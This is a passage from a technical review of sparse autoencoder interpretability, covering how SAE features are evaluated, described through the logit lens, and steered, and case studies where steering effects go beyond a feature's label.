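Researchers can also test features on texts whose meaning people have already classified, which removes the need for a describer. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word with several meanings, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as in outer space and the space between someone's teeth. The researchers checked whether the same feature fired most strongly on the word in both sentences.

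A good SAE should use the same feature for the same meaning and different features for different meanings. The second requirement is not enough by itself, because an SAE that activates features at random would meet it by almost never repeating a feature. In tests on GPT-2 Small, plain ReLU autoencoders had the best combined score on the two requirements, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though JumpReLU and TopK reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity.

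This ranking may not hold for the large public SAE collections. Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs mainly on sentences from the dataset the test is based on, and their TopK versions kept 96 to 384 features active per token, more than many public SAEs do. They also considered only the strongest feature, which may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

PS-Eval's design would work well for testing tone, however. It keeps a word the same while changing its meaning, and a similar test could use pairs that keep the illness the same while changing the tone, though PS-Eval has none.

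Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used five datasets in which each text or word belongs to a class, including news topics and six emotions. For each neuron or SAE feature, they compared the distribution of its activations across the $k$ classes:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k \sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution for class $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution in every class and 1 if its activations in different classes never overlap. The table gives the average $D$ for Gemma 2 2B on two of the datasets.

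| | News topics | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | 0.366 | 0.322 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.650 | 0.431 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.709 | 0.446 |

The SAEs separated classes better than the neurons on all five datasets, but both SAEs scored lowest on emotions, where their improvement over the neurons was also smallest. This fits the idea that SAEs separate subjects more easily than tones, although the emotion classes may just be harder to tell apart. The SAE scores may be somewhat too high, because Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 if it fires for only one class, and a feature that rarely fires is more likely to meet that condition. In an earlier version of the paper, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found that making SAEs sparser usually improved the separation but sometimes reduced it.

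Neither dataset pairs each subject with each tone. A feature that fires only on distressed texts about illness could therefore score well on both, by separating health news from sport in one and sadness from joy in the other.

### Describing what a feature writes

To learn what a feature writes, a researcher can look at the words it makes more likely. The quickest way is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At the top of a language model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final residual stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix early. For an SAE feature with decoder direction $d$, it gives

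$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the direction promotes most, and the most negative ones to those it suppresses most.

Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to check what their features represented. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the strongest feature's top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" meaning a dance, the list began with "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete words such as "balloons" and "ballistics". The logit lens shows which next tokens a direction predicts, and these may have little to do with the meaning of the current token.

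The method can reveal that a feature is bundled, but a short list of top tokens may not show it. Suppose illness words have a logit of 1 along the illness direction and 0 along the distress direction, and distress words have the reverse. The hedged feature writes $0.85\,c + 0.53\,a$, so, ignoring the rescaling, it gives illness words a logit of 0.85 and distress words 0.53. If the vocabulary has more than 50 illness words, a list of the top 50 tokens contains no distress words. Comparing the logits of a fixed set of distress words with those of neutral words would be safer.

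Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, turned this kind of reading into labels. One of their methods, VocabProj, gives a language model the top and bottom 50 tokens from the logit lens and asks for a description. The other, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts with and without the feature held at a high value, and uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most. Both need far less computation than searching a large text corpus for activating passages.

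Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ordinary ones in two tests. In the first, they checked whether sentences written to fit a description activated the feature. In the second, they generated three sets of texts from prompts such as "I think", one while strengthening the feature and the other two while each strengthening a different random feature. They then asked a judge model which set matched the description.

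Ordinary descriptions were better at predicting what activates a feature, and output-based ones were better at predicting what it does to the text, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percent. Combining all the methods gave the best results overall, but the judge still picked the right set of texts only about 66 percent of the time for residual stream features and 45 to 50 percent for MLP features, compared with 33 percent by chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite work by Paulo and colleagues in which several scores based on activating texts correlated negatively with a score based on interventions. A label's usual score may therefore be a poor guide to whether the label is suitable for steering.

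They also compared the two types of description by hand for 100 features from Gemma Scope. The descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent the output-based one was more general, and for another 23 percent the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13 percent they had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it probably understates how often the two types disagree.

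One of their examples resembles the case of illness and distress. A feature fired mainly on text about competition in business and finance, while the words it promoted were about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating texts would not mention war, so if steering with the feature produced words about war, they would look like an off-target effect.

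Output-based descriptions can also help activate features that never fire on the texts a pipeline collects. Using words from such descriptions, the researchers activated 62 percent of the apparently dead residual-stream features they tested, but only 9 percent of those from MLPs.

The methods describe a feature through individual tokens, so they may miss an emotional tone that comes from sentence rhythm or from what a narrator leaves out. The researchers also did not distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and concepts it suppresses. A feature labeled "distress" could therefore make distressed words less likely, in which case steering with it would make the text calmer.

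VocabProj is also less accurate in early layers, because it leaves out how later layers change the direction. TokenChange runs those layers, so its results include their effects. If distress words appear with TokenChange but not with VocabProj, the later layers may have added the distress, or the decoder direction may already have contained it in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot map to distress words until those layers have processed it.

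## What steering does to a model and how to read the result

Steering can reveal a second concept that a feature's label leaves out, but what the result means depends on how strongly the researcher steers, where they steer, and what they compare it with.

### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream at one layer:

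$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a token and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. The later layers then run as usual on $h'$.

Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $v$. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and put the error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

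$$h' = h + (v - f(h))\,d,$$

where $f(h)$ is the activation the feature would have had anyway.

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature fires most strongly on mentions of the bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. In the experiment that made the model describe itself as the bridge, the feature was inactive before clamping, so $f(h)$ was zero and clamping added the full clamped value at every token. Anthropic released a version of the steered model publicly as Golden Gate Claude in May 2024 and withdrew it after 24 hours.

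Clamping and addition differ on tokens where the feature is already active. Clamping a feature at 5 adds 5 where it is inactive but subtracts 3 where its activation is 8. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition to avoid this change of sign. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found that clamping made the concept appear in the text more often without reducing fluency. Wu and colleagues had earlier found addition better on Gemma models in AxBench, their benchmark of steering methods.

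*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a third variant, which passes on the modified reconstruction without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error. The text can then change even when the steering coefficient is zero, so the right baseline is a run with the SAE in place and no steering.

### The size, place and sign of the push

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream at that layer. Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the stream's typical length is about 15. With $d$ scaled to length one, coefficients below 5 did almost nothing. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear in the output, but fluency fell. Above 10, the model produced strings such as "E E E E". The best value was 8.5, roughly half the length of the stream and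 nearly twice the feature's highest natural activation. Adding a vector half as long as the stream, at right angles to it, makes the stream vector 12 percent longer and turns it by 27 degrees.

The useful range of coefficients also depended on the prompt. When the user asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 worked and 11 produced gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked. A single coefficient can therefore be too weak for some prompts in a test and too strong for others.

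Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, and the model produced nonsense at around 100 times. They suspect they needed such unnatural values because they changed one feature alone, when several related features would normally be active together. In Llama, five to ten times the maximum would mean coefficients of about 25 to 50, but Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He does not know why Claude stayed coherent at so much higher multiples.

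Other settings change the effective push without changing the coefficient:

- **Decoder length.** Duan added unscaled decoder vectors with $\alpha = 1$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the decoder vector had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect.
- **Layer.** The stream usually grows longer with depth. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report a length of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and 188 at layer 24, where their usual range of coefficients made the output collapse.
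- **Token positions.** Templeton and colleagues steered at every token, and Duan only at the last one. In a Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the stream's average length was 1,577 on the prompt and about 840 on the text the model wrote, so the same vector was nearly twice as large, in relative terms, on the generated text.

The effect of steering also depends on its sign. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for coding errors to a high positive value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that code with a bug would have produced without the bug. But subtracting a direction can also add other concepts, as in the earlier example of three concepts in a plane.

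### Why steering exposes a bundled feature

Steering along a direction adds all of its components at once. The hedged feature from the two-concept model is $d = 0.85\,c + 0.53\,a$, where $c$ is illness and $a$ is distress. Steering along it with strength 10 adds 8.5 units of illness and 5.3 of distress. It adds the same 5.3 units of distress to a calm leaflet about vaccination, where the model would have produced none by itself. With the absorbed feature, $(c+a)/\sqrt2$, the same strength adds 7.1 units of each.

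The steering coefficient doesn't change the ratio between the components, but it can change which of them are visible in the text. Suppose the text turns to illness once the first component reaches 2 and becomes distressed once the second reaches 4. The hedged feature would then seem to represent only illness at any coefficient between about 2.4 and 7.5, and a researcher who stopped at 5 would conclude that the label was complete. At 8, the distress would look like a sudden side effect of steering too hard, although it was part of the direction all along.

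### Four explanations for an unexpected effect

If steering with a feature labelled "illness" makes a text distressed, the distress could have the same four sources as Claude's self-hatred: the model blends illness and distress, the SAE merged them, the label is too narrow, or later layers added the distress. Steering that takes the model outside its normal range falls under the fourth source, because in both cases the direction itself represents only illness.

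To tell these apart, a researcher needs a direction for illness that does not come from the SAE. One candidate, $m$, is the average activation on calm medical passages minus the average on calm passages about other subjects. The researcher can compute a direction for distress, $a$, in the same way, by subtracting the average on calm passages from the average on distressed passages about the same subjects.

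| Source of the distress | Does the feature fire on calm illness text? | Does $d$ contain $a$? | Does steering with $m$ cause distress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model blends the concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The SAE merged them | Often | Yes | No |
| The label is too narrow | Weakly or not at all | Yes | No |
| Later layers add it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The push is too large | Either | No | Only when large, as with random directions |

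If the SAE merged the two concepts, subtracting the distress component from $d$ should give calmer text that is still about illness. The same result would occur if the model's own directions for the concepts overlapped, so it does not show a merger by itself. Steering with the model's own direction $m$ distinguishes the two cases, because it adds illness without distress only if the model represents the concepts separately.

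Merged features often have labels that are too narrow. The absorbed feature fires only on distressed passages about illness, and steering with it adds both distress and illness. Correcting its label to "distress about illness" would make that result unsurprising, but the direction would still mix the two concepts.

If later layers produce the distress, removing the distress component at the steered layer should change almost nothing, because there is hardly any to remove. The distress should appear in the stream some layers later. Researchers have to estimate $a$ again at each of those layers, since a model may not store a concept along the same direction in every layer.

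A model can also react to text it has already written, which may be why Claude 3 Sonnet alternated racist screeds with disgust at itself. If so, words of disgust should become more likely only after the first hateful sentences. If the feature's direction itself contains the disgust, those words should become more likely from the first steered token. Another test would be to steer a version of the model that was not trained to avoid writing hateful text.

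Steering with the model's own direction $m$ can fail for reasons unrelated to the four sources. Templeton and colleagues built similar vectors from very few examples for seven concepts whose features steered well. Only two of the vectors worked about as well as the features. If steering with $m$ causes no distress, the result is therefore informative only if $m$ does bring illness into the text.

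### Controls

Testing several coefficients of both signs shows whether an effect grows gradually with the coefficient's size or appears only once the text becomes incoherent. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that, across 67 features, the scores for on-target changes under positive and negative coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.90. Some features affected the labelled content with either sign and others with neither, so researchers have to check whether the two signs change the content in opposite directions, not only whether it changes. Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones, and about 35 percent of cases showed no change.

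Steering with a random direction of the same size as the real one shows how much any push of that size disturbs the model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from an event category called SOCIAL at six strengths. At strength 16, a random direction lowered the share of SOCIAL events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, steering towards SOCIAL raised the share by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes are about +17 and −24, so steering away seems stronger instead. The study used only one random direction, and another might have behaved differently.

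A direction drawn at random from the whole space may also be the wrong comparison. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines the use of SAEs to suppress personal information, points out that such a direction is almost perpendicular to the region where the model's activations lie, so it might disrupt predictions more than an SAE direction would for purely geometric reasons. As a second control, the paper applies the decoder directions of 20 other working features from the same SAE, at the same positions and sizes.

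*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested directions computed from contrasting pairs of examples against three controls: pushes of the same size in other directions, directions computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and random directions scaled to disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions increased the intended behavior by an average of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero. Results like these make it unlikely that the behavior changed just because the push was too large. They do not show that a direction contains only one concept, because a direction that mixed illness and distress would also beat a random one.

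Coherence measures identify outputs that are no longer worth interpreting. Khan and colleagues discarded a completion if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable under the unsteered model. These rules removed about 24 percent of the outputs at layer 20. Incoherent text can also make measurements of steering's effect less reliable. In the same study, an automatic test for refusals agreed with an independent judge on 78 percent of completions overall but on only 50 percent at the highest steering coefficient. A classifier for emotional tone could fail in the same way, so researchers should check its accuracy separately at each steering strength.

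Ablation avoids large pushes by subtracting only the feature's natural contribution, $f(h)\,d$, from the model's activations on text where the feature fires. If this makes distress words less likely on a distressed medical passage, the feature's direction carries distress that affects the model's output at ordinary activation levels. On a calm passage, the hedged feature fires at 0.85, and ablating it leaves $0.28\,c - 0.45\,a$. The distress component starts at zero and becomes negative. This is a sign of bundling, because ablating a clean illness feature would not lower the distress component.

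The test prompts also include some without the labelled content. If steering towards "illness" makes a recipe sound distressed before it mentions any illness, the distress is unlikely to be a reaction to the subject. A calm medical prompt tests the opposite case. It is already about illness, so steering should change only how prominent that subject is.

### Features that detect and features that write

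Arad and colleagues measured how far a feature's effect on the output matches the text that activates it. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and recorded the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$. The score is the increase in

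$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In a test of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

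A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This shows how later layers can turn a direction into a different word even when the feature's label is accurate. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

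Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in a generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same tokens. On AxBench, a more independent check, filtering raised the SAE score for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07. The filter selects features that reliably promote their listed words, but it does not check for changes in tone.

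Selecting features by their logit lens tokens could reject useful ones in middle layers. For Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature, those tokens include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which are unrelated to the tower, yet steering with the feature made the model mention the tower.

Other results also show that a feature's activation does not reliably indicate its influence on the output. In two worked examples, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how strongly features fired and how much ablating them changed the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several tasks and steering methods and found that choosing the features whose activations best track a behavior does not give the best steering.

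### An audit with known concepts

In a real model, a mismatch between reading and writing could reflect a poor choice of tokens or prompts. Bal removed this uncertainty by using a toy model that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. He trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on its activations and matched each concept to the decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity.

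Bal then tested each match in two ways. In the ablation test, only the chosen concept was present, and he switched off its matched feature. In the steering test, the concept was absent, and he forced the feature on with the correct sign. Both tests measure specificity, the change in the chosen concept's output divided by the average change in the other concepts' outputs.

In the better SAE, two of the 22 matched features never fired when their concept was present, although their cosines were above 0.999. The toy model had stored each of these concepts in the opposite direction to another concept, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each pair. Because feature activations cannot be negative, the feature fired for only one concept in the pair. Ablating it therefore had no effect on the other concept, but steering it in the negative direction produced that concept, with specificities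 of 310 and 203 for the two features. Across two SAEs, Bal found five such pairs, with steering specificities from 143 to 310 and ablation effects of exactly zero.

If a language model stored calm and distress in this way, one feature could serve for both. Its label, based on the texts that activate it, might be "calm". Steering with a negative coefficient would then add distress to the output as well as make it less calm, and the activating texts would not show this.

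The audit shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the five pairs come from one training run of a toy model. The headline figure, that up to 77 percent of well-matched features in a poor SAE never fire for their concept, is also unreliable because it counts all 22 matched pairs, most of which fell short of the standard for a good match. In a later run, 18 pairs met the standard and only three never fired.

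Bal then applied the method to a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those features never fired for its concept. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This feature may combine many concepts, or the prompts may have produced directions that resemble one another for unrelated reasons.

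### Predicting steering effects in advance

Since steering every feature is expensive, two studies from 2026 tried to predict the results from the SAE alone or from ordinary activations.

Duan measured side effects in 300 features from each of four models. Stability is the average cosine between the change in the logits on one text and the average change over all texts, so it is high if the feature pushes the output the same way everywhere. Collateral spread counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. For a small push, the change in a later feature $j$ is approximately

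$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot d,$$

where $g_j$ is the direction to which that feature is most sensitive. A decoder direction that overlaps with many such directions should therefore disturb many later features.

A regression on statistics such as decoder geometry, co-activation with other features and direct effects on the logits predicted side effects better than firing frequency did. The average gain in rank correlation ranged from 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 Small it was crowding, which measures how close a feature's direction is to its neighbors'. In Llama, the best predictor of collateral spread was the size of the direct effect on the logits.

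Duan then used the predictions to pick clean and messy features for a test on new texts.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

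Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2 Small. Neither directly measures off-target effects in the text. Steering a feature that represents only illness should still change later features for hospitals and doctors, and those changes count as collateral. A bundled feature that adds distress to every text could also have excellent stability.

Khan and colleagues predicted how strongly they would have to steer a feature to change a model's behavior. For features related to refusing harmful requests, they measured the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features in more crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, with the strongest rank correlation, −0.55, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The predictions separated easy-to-steer features from hard ones with scores between 0.61 and 0.82 across conditions, where 0.5 is chance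 and 1 is perfect.

The method ranks features but does not predict the required coefficient. The relationship between crowding and this coefficient was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the strongest correlation was −0.27, and disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3 8B, the two were unrelated among the features that responded.

Crowding probably helps because a push along one direction also moves the model along all nearby directions. The neighbors of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features. Part of an easily steered feature's effect may therefore come from concepts outside its label. Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects, but Duan found that in GPT-2 Small, features in crowded neighborhoods also caused more collateral change.

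## Experiments in which the label and the effect differ

Claude's self-hatred is one example, and it doesn't show how often a feature's effects go beyond its label. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the features had labels about social bias or politics. The researchers steered each one at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and scored the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

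### Features that change answers on other topics

At steering strengths between −5 and 5, none of the 29 features did much harm to the model's general knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell steeply. At a strength of 12, a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" led the model to answer a prompt about a nurse with remarks about elementary school teachers. Anthropic therefore measured bias only between −5 and 5, where side effects are less likely to come from steering too strongly.

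The gender feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent. The label names a topic, so it doesn't indicate whether steering will make the model more or less gender-biased, and it gives no reason to expect a change in age bias. A feature for opposing abortion also affected another topic, raising the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9.

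The link between abortion and immigration also appears without an SAE. Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, gave the model written instructions about abortion and then asked it about immigration. The model gave anti-immigration answers 51.5 percent of the time when told to generally oppose abortion, compared with 16.3 percent when told to generally support abortion rights. Instructions about immigration also shifted its answers about abortion.

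This supports the explanation that the model itself connects the two positions, though it doesn't show where. Their directions may overlap at the steered layer, or either position may lead later layers to represent the speaker as conservative. The pattern is also uneven, since an instruction to support abortion rights *strongly* gave 40.9 percent. Durmus et al. did not run this test for gender and age bias, so any of the four explanations could account for that side effect.

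The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not steer with random directions of the same size, which would have shown how much the answers change under any disturbance that large. They also estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

Two other features had broad effects that fit their labels. Strengthening either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores on all nine dimensions of the benchmark. Steering with the second feature at a strength of 5 lowered age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent. A broad effect is therefore not by itself evidence that a feature is bundled. Strengthening the neutrality feature also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the same benchmark, possibly because the model gave a definite answer less often, even when the question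 supported one.

### A disclaimer feature that changes the speaker

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that steering one feature at one strength is not enough to check a label. They vary the strength and sign, steer several features at once, and compare the results with those from steering along random directions. They call the full set of runs a steering grid.

Their clearest case is feature 3997 from a Gemma Scope SAE, which they steered in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Its label describes disclaimers in which the model calls itself an AI and compares itself with humans. At each steering strength, they collected 12 answers to each of three prompts, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?". They counted the answers that contained a disclaimer and those that used "we" more than "I" in their opening sentences.

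| Steering coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a "we" voice |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% |

An overly large push is unlikely to explain the "we" voice, which is already common at −100. Even −200 is only about a quarter of the residual stream's average length at this layer, which is 772. At −200 the text is about as varied as normal text, and 88.9 percent of the answers are intact, meaning that they repeat no five-word phrase and have a varied vocabulary. The text becomes repetitive at −400 and +400.

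Most answers in the "we" voice still contain a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing it. If every answer at −200 uses "we" and 61.1 percent contain a disclaimer, then 61.1 percent contain both. The two behaviors respond to the feature at different strengths, which suggests that its direction affects the choice of speaker as well as the disclaimer.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the label is too narrow. Disclaimers usually begin with phrases such as "As a large language model, I", so a feature for a single AI speaker would fire on them, and a person or model labeling the feature from those texts could easily mention only the disclaimers. But the paper doesn't compare the feature's direction with the model's own direction for "I" and "we". Later layers could also be switching to "we" because the usual speaker has become less likely. The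 evidence comes from one feature and three prompts, and the researchers checked whether random directions in Gemma produced broken text, but not whether they produced a "we" voice.

A weaker version of this effect appeared in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Strengthening a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" should produce more disclaimers, but at a coefficient of +500, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5 percent to 34.4 percent, and the model began to write about its deep contemplation. Only 12 of the 96 steered answers were intact, and most of the rest repeated the same phrases. Without steering, 89 of 96 were intact.

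The researchers also tested this feature's label. They gave language models the four texts that activated the feature most strongly and asked for a description, without saying where the texts came from. The models described introspective reflection, not disclaimers. In two other runs, models given texts written under steering described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". So the original label was too narrow even for the texts that activate the feature, and a different label would have made the contemplative voice less surprising. But all the activating texts were answers to the researchers' own introspective prompts, and passages from a broader range of writing might have led to a better label.

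### Screening for other clean cases

To see whether such changes are common, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered 50 Qwen features at five strengths on six prompts, producing 12,000 texts. They decided in advance to count a feature if the words typical of its normal texts became much rarer while the output stayed coherent. One feature met this rule, but its output was words separated by commas, such as ", I, as, have, no", so none of the 50 provided another clean case.

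This doesn't mean that such features are rare. The rule could not even detect the contemplative voice, because text in that voice contains more of the feature's typical words. Qwen was usually already repeating itself at the strengths that changed its style, which left little coherent text in which to find a change. The researchers did not run the screen on Gemma or Llama, which stay coherent over a wider range of strengths, and they give no estimate of how common the effect is.

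The screen also showed that the usual coherence checks can misjudge steered text. Simple detectors, which look for very short outputs and for words or characters repeated in a row, found no broken text in the Qwen case at +500, although the text's vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Checking how probable the text is under the unsteered model can be worse. Under that model, the broken, comma-separated text was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal output, while the contemplative text, a real change of voice, was 6.8 times as surprising. A cutoff between these values would keep the broken text and discard the contemplative text.

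### Suppressing three features together

An off-target effect can also stay hidden until a researcher changes several features at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, whose decoder directions are nearly perpendicular (the largest cosine is 0.24). Suppressing any one feature at a coefficient of −500 left recipes and tire-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three at that coefficient produced a soup recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with meaningless codes in place of the details.

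The three directions added together form a vector almost twice as long as one alone, so the vector's size could have caused the effect. The researchers compared several interventions and counted the texts that contained such codes.

| Intervention | Texts with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone at −1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
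| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 |

All of these interventions change the stream by a similar amount, so a large change alone is not enough to produce the codes. The other sets of features also caused a lot of damage, but of a different kind. Simple detectors flagged up to 54 percent of the texts for one of these sets.

None of the three labels predicts that the model will lose the ability to fill in a recipe. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that all three directions carry content and that the model can rely on the others when one is missing. If so, much of the effect depends on how later layers use the directions, but the researchers did not measure those layers. Four of the seven flagged texts came from one recipe prompt, so the count is fragile. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with an equally large push damaged the text about as much as suppressing three,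 so the extra damage from suppressing three in that model may have come only from the larger push.

If several features carry distress, ablating only one of them might leave a passage's tone unchanged. Researchers who ablate one feature at a time could then wrongly conclude that a bundled feature does not carry distress.

### One feature, different effects in different contexts

Most steering tests rely on the assumption that a feature has roughly the same effect wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by removing one active feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recording how the model's logits changed. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features.

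If feature $j$ has activation $z$ in a context, removing it changes the SAE's reconstruction by $-z\,d_j$. The size of this change varies between contexts, but its direction never does. The change in the logits, $\Delta^{(i)}$ in context $i$, can point in a different direction each time because the later layers also respond to the rest of the text. Hoang and colleagues treat the changes from $n$ contexts as a cloud of vectors and measure their agreement with the average cosine between pairs,

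$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\big(\Delta^{(i)},\Delta^{(k)}\big).$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always moves the logits in the same direction. It is close to zero both when the changes are unrelated and when half of them point one way and half the opposite way. The researchers therefore also check whether the changes lie along a single line, in a few distinct directions, or in a small subspace. They call a cloud of changes diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions, and leave it undefined if none of their categories fits.

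They expected the result to depend on a feature's role. A value-like feature carries particular information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature helps with an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find value-like features, they used a test that selects features that change the country a model associates with a city. The table covers the selected features that had at least eight usable contexts.

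| SAE | Value-like features | One direction | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 1,860 (24.1%) | 4,760 (61.7%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) | 277 (23.7%) | 441 (37.8%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 452 (25.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |

The few remaining features pushed both ways along one line or in several distinct directions.

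To study pointer-like features, the researchers used four tasks: copying, looking up labels, applying made-up rules, and translating words, which also draws on the model's knowledge. They selected features that were active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples. Of the 239 selections, 159 had undefined geometry and 74 were diffuse. Only three had one consistent direction, and another three stayed within a small subspace.

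Many of these features were still important for the model's performance. In the TopK SAE, switching off all nine features selected for the label task at once reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while switching off random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6 percent on average. A feature that helps copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can be important without promoting any fixed set of words.

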